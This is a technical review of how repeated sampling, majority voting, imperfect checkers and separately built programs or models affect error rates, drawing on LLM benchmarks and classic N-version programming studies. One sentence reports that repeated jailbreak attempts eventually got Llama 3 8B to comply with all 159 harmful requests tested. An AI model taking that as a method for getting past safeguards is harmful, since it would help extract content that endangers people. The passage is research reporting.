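Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that error-incoherence does not measure how much a model's answers vary between samples. They invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code. The first two columns of the table give their examples and scores. The last two show how often a sample differs from the most common answer and what share of the errors a vote over a very large number of samples would remove, if the nine answers reflected the model's true probabilities.

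| Right answer, wrong answer B, wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Samples that depart from the most common answer | Errors that a large vote removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 11% | 100% |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 11% | −12.5% |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 56% | 100% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 67% | 0% |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score, while one that is wrong eight times in nine gets 0.125, even though both depart from their usual answer equally often. This happens because the code averages logarithms of probabilities and replaces a probability of 0 with 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is about −27.6. With nine samples, an answer with one more vote than another gets about 21 times its weight in the average, so the most common answer gets nearly all the weight. If that answer is right, the bias vanishes and all the error counts as variance.

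For single-letter answers, Graham and colleagues derive an approximation for a whole set of questions,

$$\text{error-incoherence}\approx\frac{\sum(1-\hat p_m)}{\sum(1-\hat p_g)}$$

where p̂_m is the share of a question's samples that give the most common answer and p̂_g the share that give the right one. The measure is therefore the number of samples that depart from the most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong.

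This ratio comes closer to measuring whether voting would help. When the model's most common answer to a question is right, every different answer is an error that a large vote removes. When the most common answer is wrong, different answers still raise the ratio, but voting doesn't correct the error, and it discards any sampled answers that were right. Incoherence is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that a large vote removes. The two are equal only if the model never varies on the questions where its most common answer is wrong.

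In the first section's table of invented replies, nine of the 40 samples differ from the most common answer in their row, and 21 are wrong. Incoherence is therefore 9/21, or 43%. Voting leaves two of the five questions wrong, equivalent to 16 wrong samples, so it removes 5/21, or 24%, of the errors. The two percentages differ because of the ball question, where the two samples that differed from the most common answer were right.

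Incoherence can also rise as a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model is always wrong on 60 of 100 questions and right 80% of the time on the rest. It gives something other than its most common answer in 8% of samples and is wrong in 68%, so its incoherence is 8/68, or 0.12. A larger model is always wrong on 10 questions and right 95% of the time on the other 90. It gives something other than its most common answer in 4.5% of samples and is wrong in 14.5%, so its incoherence is 4.5/14.5, or 0.31. Voting removes 12% of the small model's errors and 31% of the larger model's.

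Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance. They found that larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but often more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest fifth of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used four other measures, including the entropy of the answers and the chance that two samples disagree, and all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The larger models' answers therefore varied less, even where variance accounted for a larger share of their error.

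The objection is weaker against the comparison of longer and shorter samples for the same question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, so the denominator of the ratio hardly changed. For models that answered with a single letter, higher incoherence must therefore mean that more samples differed from the most common answer.

Variation may not be a fault if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, that were meant to exclude both explanations. They drew 20 answers to each question, and a language model grouped the answers so that no one could consistently hold answers from two different groups. The entropy of the groups averaged 0.06 for 16 commercial chat models, compared with 0.89 for a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on insecure code. The measure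 doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that always repeats the same mistake would score as perfectly coherent.

### Where agreement on a wrong answer comes from

When most samples agree on a wrong answer, the agreement could come from a fixed preference for that answer or from dependence between the samples. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this agreement a fixed preference explains in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. Their data include several runs per question, each with its own samples and plurality vote.

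For each run in which the vote chose a wrong answer, they recorded the agreement, which is the share of samples that gave the winning answer. They used the other runs on the same question to estimate the probability of a right answer and the distribution of wrong answers. From these estimates they simulated new runs with independent samples, kept the runs in which the vote was wrong, and measured their agreement. The *mechanical coverage* is the simulated agreement divided by the real agreement. A value of 1 means that independent draws from a fixed distribution of answers reproduce all the agreement observed.

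| Models and data | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of GPT-4.1, runs by many people | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open models, one prompt and fixed settings | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

A fixed preference was enough for the open models, as expected if separate samples are independent once the input is fixed. The gap for GPT-4.1 probably arises because its runs are the student runs from Ding's study, in which 53 people each wrote their own prompts. Two runs on the same question could therefore have different inputs and different preferred answers, so a preference estimated from one run would fit the other poorly.

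Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by giving each simulated run its own preference. On AIME, this produced more agreement than the real runs showed, with coverage between 1.4 and 2.1. But all the GPT-4.1 results came from the students' runs and all the open-model results came from the controlled runs, so the data cannot rule out a difference between the models themselves.

Wrong answers also concentrated on particular options. When the simulation spread GPT-4.1's errors evenly over the wrong options, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement. Also ignoring differences between questions gave even less accurate results. The largest GPT-4.1 model was right in 47% of its samples on GPQA. If it had been right 47% of the time on every question, with its errors spread evenly, a vote over 50 samples would have been wrong in about 0.6% of runs, but it was actually wrong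 in 52%.

The values slightly above 1 for the open models are a small-sample effect. A preference estimated from a few runs usually looks more concentrated than it is, because some answers come up too often by chance and others not at all. Zhang and colleagues simulated data that a fixed preference fully explained, and their method still gave values that were 0.012 to 0.053 too high on AIME. The excess disappeared when they used the true preferences instead of the estimates.

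### Estimating the repeatable share of error

The *repeatable share of error* is the fraction of wrong samples that fall on questions whose modal answer is wrong. In the first section's table it is 14/21, or 67%, assuming the most common answer in each row is the model's modal answer. Anyone with labelled questions can estimate it by drawing k samples per question, but the obvious method is biased when k is small.

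That method treats the most common of the k answers as the modal answer and counts the wrong samples on every question where that answer is wrong. With k = 1, the only sample is the most common answer, so every error counts as repeatable. With a few more samples, chance errors can still make the most common answer wrong, and the method then counts those errors too.

A better estimate keeps the two steps apart, as Zhang and colleagues did with whole runs:

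1. Choose questions that represent the intended use, and fix the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. Each sample needs fresh random numbers and must not come from a cache.
2. Draw k samples per question and put the answers into a common form, so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as one answer.
3. For each wrong sample, find the most common answer among the other k − 1 samples for that question. Count the error as repeatable if this answer is also wrong. If several answers tie, count the fraction of them that are wrong.
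4. Divide the number of repeatable errors by the number of wrong samples.

The result estimates the chance that, when one sample is wrong, a vote over the k − 1 others is wrong too. As k grows, this chance approaches the repeatable share, provided no two answers are tied for most likely.

The next table gives the average result of each method on two invented systems that answer yes-or-no questions. The mixed system, from the section on differing failure rates, has a repeatable share of 72%. The close system fails 40% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half, so its repeatable share is 60%.

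| Samples in each vote | Mixed, obvious method | Mixed, other samples only | Close, obvious method | Close, other samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65.7% | 100% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 70.2% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| 31 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 57.4% |
| 101 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Voting on the other samples removes the double counting, but a small vote can still misidentify the model's most common answer, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If every question failed 40% of the time, the true repeatable share would be zero, but a vote over 15 other samples would estimate it at 21%.

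The number of samples required therefore depends on how many questions are nearly tied. In the mixed system, five samples per vote are enough because each question fails either rarely or almost always. In the close system, even 31 samples leave an error of more than two percentage points. A large gap between the two methods' estimates is a sign that k is too small, although the true share may not lie between them. Hägele and colleagues found that their average bias and variance for o3-mini on GPQA settled at around 30 samples per question, but they caution that the values for individual questions might not have settled by then. A tester with a limited budget can draw extra samples only for the questions where the two leading answers are nearly tied, and judge those questions on the new samples alone.

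To compute the error bar, the tester should resample whole questions, because samples from the same question are correlated. Zhang and colleagues obtained stable estimates of mechanical coverage from pilots of 25 questions, but estimating a share of errors requires more questions. If a model is wrong on only a few of the 25, one question can change the result a lot.

Wrong labels inflate the estimated share of repeatable errors, because a model that consistently answers such a question correctly is marked wrong every time. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of its samples and 1% of the labels are wrong. About a third of the apparent errors then come from the labels, and almost all of those look repeatable. Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade answers against the labels and found that it disagreed with a human grader in one of 300 cases, but that check covers the grading, not the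 labels. A tester should check by hand the questions on which every sample gives the same "wrong" answer before trusting a high repeatable share.

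## Experiments in which a checker picks among the samples

If a checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, one right sample is enough, so repetition works whenever p(x) is below 1, even if the most common answer is wrong. About three quarters of the samples are wrong on the first section's question about the ball, but a set of 17 samples includes a right answer more than 99% of the time.

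The same reasoning gave the bound for one-sided error, but an RP algorithm also has a known minimum chance of finding a yes when the answer is yes, so after enough failed runs its user can safely conclude that the answer is no. A language model has no such minimum, so if a checker rejects 1,000 samples, the chance that the next one is right could be 1 in 10,000 or zero.

If a checker sometimes rejects right answers, the main effect is a slower search. If the checker accepts a right answer with probability t, the chance that k samples produce no accepted right answer is (1 − t(1 − p(x)))ᵏ, so halving t roughly doubles the number of samples needed. The search fails completely only if the checker rejects every right answer the model can produce.

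### Coverage over thousands of samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took up to 10,000 samples per problem from language models. Three of their five benchmarks came with automatic checkers. CodeContests has test cases for competitive programming problems, MiniF2F uses the Lean proof assistant, and SWE-bench Lite uses the test suites of real software projects. For GSM8K and MATH, they compared each final answer with the known one.

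| Model and benchmark | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |

At the time, the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite solved 43% of the problems. Repetition could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the Pythia models' coverage on CodeContests stayed at zero even with 10,000 samples.

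Some of the 57% on MATH may be lucky guesses, because a sample counted as right if its final answer matched. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. They did not check Pythia's solutions or any solutions to MATH problems.

To estimate coverage at k samples, they drew a larger number N and counted the C right ones for each problem. The estimate for that problem is

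$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no right answer. If one of ten samples is right, for example, half of the sets of five contain it, so the estimate at k = 5 is 50%. Using the observed failure rate of 0.9 as p in 1 − pᵏ would give 41%, and that method underestimates coverage on average.

Coverage on MATH shows how much a perfect checker could achieve, but most users of a model don't have the answer key. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways to choose an answer without it: a plurality vote, the sample with the highest score from a *reward model* (a network trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over that range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Most of the newly solved problems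 had right answers in only a tiny share of samples, too few to win a vote, and the reward model did not reliably pick them out.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right in 27% of its samples on these MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates from the same data that the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

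Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on Brown's data that failure falls exponentially with k on each problem but only as a power of k on average. The beta distribution from the section on differing failure rates shows where the power law comes from. Its average chance of k failures in a row can be written as

$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[p(x)^k\right]=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+i}\right)$$

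The fraction β/(α + β + i) is the chance that the next attempt succeeds after i failures. It shrinks as i grows because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. For large i, each factor is close to exp(−β/i). The sum of 1/i up to k grows like ln k, so the product is roughly a constant times exp(−β ln k), which equals k^(−β).

With β = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples only halves the share of unsolved problems. But on a single problem that the model solves in 1% of samples, going from 100 samples to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 0.004%.

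The beta distribution is only one example. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. If the density of the success rate s is proportional to s^(b−1) near zero, the share of unsolved problems falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of this shape.

The power law is therefore absent if every problem has a success rate above some minimum s₀, because the average chance of failure after k samples is then at most (1 − s₀)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found a case close to this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Repeated attempts eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B on all 159 requests, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law would predict. The power law also breaks down when the model always fails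 on some inputs, as in the earlier case. Any benchmark can fit a power law only over a limited range of k, because it has a finite number of problems and the change in the average failure rate eventually depends mostly on the hardest solvable one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the exponent by fitting a distribution to the success rates instead of a line to the coverage curve. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. Iyengar's forecasts for real problems did not show the same advantage. Forecasts of coverage at up to 8,192 samples, made from 32 samples per problem, were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points with a fitted distribution and 2.6 with a fitted power law.

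### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the software returns the first answer that it accepts. A sample is right and accepted with probability (1 − p)t, and wrong and accepted with probability pf. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

$$A=\frac{(1-p)\,t}{(1-p)\,t+p\,f}$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Taking more samples makes the checker more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer after k samples is A times the chance that the checker has accepted at least one. The result is the same if the software picks at random among all the accepted answers.

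The table takes a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Failure rate p | Samples | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 7.7% | 38.1% | 54.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.2% |

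Repetition still raises the chance of a right answer on the harder input from 1% to 17%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong one from 5% to 83%, and the user can't tell the two apart. For 99% of accepted answers on that input to be right, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in every 9,800 wrong answers.

The formula describes one input. Over a mixture of inputs, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong as the limit on attempts rises. Suppose half of the inputs are hard, with p = 0.1, and half are easy, with p = 0.99, and the checker is the same. After one attempt, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong, since most of them come from the easy half. After 100 attempts, the checker has accepted answers for the hard half too, and 42% of those are wrong.

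In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with a few tests per task, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and treated a program as correct only if it also passed the added ones. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

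Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For several weak models, accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would bring those models to GPT-4o's accuracy. The wrongly accepted programs were concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in one analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right.

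Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each right program and −c to each wrong one. Returning an accepted answer then has positive expected value only if A exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 the threshold is 80%, and a checker with t = 1 and f = 0.05 meets it only on inputs where p is below about 83%. The user doesn't know p, but repeated rejections suggest that it is high, so at some point it is better to give up. In their experiments with c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for extra samples. When c was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

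Iyengar repeated the measurement with 17 models and reports that stronger models have a higher "false-positive rate" on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because the two papers use the term for different quantities. Iyengar's is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl's is 1 − A, the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's errors may be subtler and pass more often, but it makes fewer of them. With invented failure rates of 90% for Vicuna and 10% for GPT-4o, and tests that accept every right program, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be right and 97% of GPT-4o's. Because f varies between models, a developer who switches models has to measure it again.

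Real tests also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests' reference solutions through its tests and found that some solutions labeled correct failed on 35 of 122 problems. With few samples, such rejections can outweigh the benefit of checking. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting the attempt only if a language model rated it at least 50% likely to be right lowered this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

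### Best-of-n selection

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. *Best-of-n selection* draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need a threshold for acceptance, so it always returns an answer. But as n grows, the selected answer's score tends to rise, and the checker may be less accurate at high scores.

For example, suppose 30% of samples are right and score 8, 69% are wrong and score 5, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 9. With n samples, the selected answer is right if at least one sample scores 8 and none scores 9, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ. This rises from 30% for one sample to 88% for ten, then falls to 37% for 100. Iyengar shows that, in general, as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest possible scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies this "overoptimization"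 mathematically and proposes a selection method that limits it.

Best-of-n accuracy often levels off early as samples are added. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined it on 185 sets of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. The median accuracy curve was within about three percentage points of its highest value by ten samples. At 64 samples, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was right came from differences between questions, meaning that on many questions selection had become reliably right or reliably wrong.

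They also warn against choosing the best n from such a curve, because the highest point is partly due to luck. To guard against this, the error bars must hold for every n at once. For 100 questions and all values of n up to 64, a standard design would need 192,000 answers to get within three points. Their design, which covers every question in each round so that differences between questions add no noise, needed 79,133.

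Trained checkers can still do better than majority voting. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), small checkers trained by reinforcement learning did so on mathematics problems with up to 16 candidate solutions. But a checker that works well on one benchmark may not work on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker checkers. On MATH-500, the answer Weaver scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

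*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the judge's scoring without any training. A language model reads two attempts at a task and rates each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable rating, which led to ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work in a command line. The paper's method instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. The attempts it selected solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench V2. A perfect checker choosing from every attempt by every system on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%, but part of that gap is due to the much larger pool of attempts.

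### Running the checker again

Running a checker several times on the same answer does not correct its errors if the checker is a program that compares outputs or prices. On the question about the ball, for example, a checker that adds the two prices but does not compare them accepts 10 cents every time.

A language model acting as a judge varies from run to run, but its failure rate depends on the answer it is judging, because that answer is part of its input. The failure rate of the model that wrote the answer depends on the question in the same way. Taking the majority verdict over repeated calls therefore helps only when the judge is wrong about an answer less than half the time. If it accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of nine calls accepts it only 2% of the time, but if it accepts the answer 80% of the time, the majority accepts it 98% of the time.

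Whether the vote makes accepted answers more reliable overall depends on how it changes f and t. A depends on these only through the ratio f/t, so a vote lowers A if it multiplies f by more than it multiplies t. Iyengar measured f and t with eight language-model judges, choosing one at random for each call.

| Benchmark | Change in f, nine calls instead of one | Change in t | Change in right answers returned, 64 samples |
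|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | about zero |
| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra calls mostly confirmed the mistakes. On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the extra calls helped. Repeated calls to a single judge would probably vary less than calls to eight different judges, so a vote would correct fewer errors.

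Kwok and colleagues repeated the evaluations of a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs of attempts in which it preferred the successful one from 74.7% to 77.4%, which removed only about a tenth of its errors. Combining its scores on three criteria gave 78.3%, while each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%.

Some software tests are also random. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Rerunning such a test helps only if the testing software combines the results sensibly. If it accepts a program that passes any one of ten runs, a wrong program with a 10% chance of passing each run has a 65% chance of being accepted. Requiring every run to pass would nearly always reject that program, but it would also reject some correct ones.

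A wrong program will pass every rerun if the tests never trigger its fault. In the task with the list of positive numbers, a single test with a decimal in the list would have exposed the fault.

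## Experiments that combine separately built programs and models

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples only reinforces the error. A different model might answer correctly because other people built it and trained it differently. In the 1970s, software engineers similarly hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs, and they later measured how often such programs fail on the same input.

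### From triplicated hardware to separately written programs

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed computers in which three identical modules do the same work and a voting circuit passes on the majority output. If each module works with probability R and the modules fail independently, the majority output is correct with probability 3R² − 2R³, which is 0.9997 for R = 0.99. In one of their examples, a computer has a 37% chance of surviving its mission. Triplicating the whole machine would lower this to 31%, because voting reduces reliability when R is below one half. Dividing the machine into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises it to 95%, if the voting circuits never fail, because each module is far more reliable than the whole machine.

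Parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, so it is fair to assume that their failures are independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption does not carry over directly to software. A program's faults are design mistakes, so three copies of it contain the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams therefore write separate programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

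Some systems run only two programs, which can detect a failure but can't correct it by majority vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red when the outputs of two programs differed.

### 27 programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million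 random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

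The published counts also show what happens to two or three programs picked at random from the 27.

| Per million inputs | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs both fail | 13.0 | 0.36 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 36.7 | 1.1 |

A majority vote over three programs therefore failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

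Some programs written by students at different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. By chance alone, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Some programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Other shared mistakes rarely made programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when arithmetic has limited precision, but this made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

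### Criticism of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 tests inadequate. They also argued that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, and cited a UCLA experiment with a stricter process. Programmers there removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers counted faults and never tested whether failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's own data, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms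 and intermediate results, which would have made the programs more alike.

The best evidence for the critics' view comes from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a process close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement. However, the researchers again found that failures were not independent.

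Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph argued that a vote produces a wrong output only if a majority of the programs make similar errors, since dissimilar errors leave no majority. Knight and Leveson count a missing output as a failure too, because the purpose of the vote is to keep the system working. The distinction between a wrong output and a missing one would matter more for a question-answering system that can say "don't know".

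Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that the technique is useless. Aviation regulators require critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at that level of reliability.

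### Why independent work produces dependent failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarise. It starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, when someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write. Two teams that work independently amount to two independent picks, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

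$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\theta(x)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb E_x[\theta(x)]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}_x(\theta(x))$$

This is the earlier formula for two failures in a row, with a newly written program in place of a new sample. The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, the two programs both fail on 13.0 inputs in a million, and the first term accounts for 0.36 of those, so nearly all the coincident failures come from differences in difficulty between inputs.

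A second program was still very useful. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input only 1.8% of the time, although this was 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to *forced diversity*, in which the teams have to work in different ways, for example with different algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

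$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=p_Ap_B+\mathrm{Cov}_x(\theta_A(x),\theta_B(x))$$

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. Suppose each method produces programs that fail 10% of the time on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, for an average of 1%. Two programs written by the same method fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times as often as independence predicts. If the two methods have different hard inputs, a program from each will never fail together. The covariance is then negative, and the pair does better than independent programs would.

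Even when the methods' hard inputs overlap, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because 2θ_Aθ_B never exceeds θ_A² + θ_B². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs written by the better method.

### A backup that may have no faults

The covariance is hard to estimate for a particular system, but Littlewood and Rushby found a case where it isn't needed. They were considering the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

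Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and let p_B now be the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. A perfect backup never fails, so

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le\Pr[A\text{ fails and }B\text{ is imperfect}]=p_A\,p_B$$

The inequality comes from the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The equality holds because whether the backup is imperfect does not depend on the demand. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main system gives no information about whether the backup has a fault, though it may show that the demand was difficult. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the probability that both systems fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

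Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and a single doubt can affect both estimates. For example, if the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to causes that would make both systems fail, which changes the bound to C + (1 − C)P_A P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates assuming no such cause exists. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of C. This value doubles the bound in the example, and no improvement to either system can bring the bound below C.

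A language model paired with a proof assistant that checks its proofs is a similar combination, since the model often fails but the checker may be perfect. A mistake in translating the theorem into the assistant's language would be a shared cause of failure, because a valid proof would then prove the wrong statement. The product bound covers only one attempt per problem. If the model keeps trying until the assistant accepts a proof, the chance that it submits at least one wrong proof approaches 1 on hard problems, and only the small p_B still limits the user's risk.

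### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, now that language models have made code cheap to produce. Whether those versions fail on the same inputs depends partly on how similar the models' errors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which has 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. They would have matched a third of the time if each model had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42.3% of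 the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Chance agreement is lower there because most of the questions have ten options.

Wrong answers matched more often when two models came from the same company, had a similar size or shared a base architecture. They also matched more often when both models were more accurate. According to the paper's regression on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average do so on about 74%. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this increase, because two accurate models would both give the true answer and both be marked wrong.

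One pair of models can agree more often than another when both models are wrong, yet give the same wrong answer to fewer questions overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 8% and give the same answer on three quarters of those. The weak models give the same wrong answer to 15% of all questions and the strong ones to 6%.

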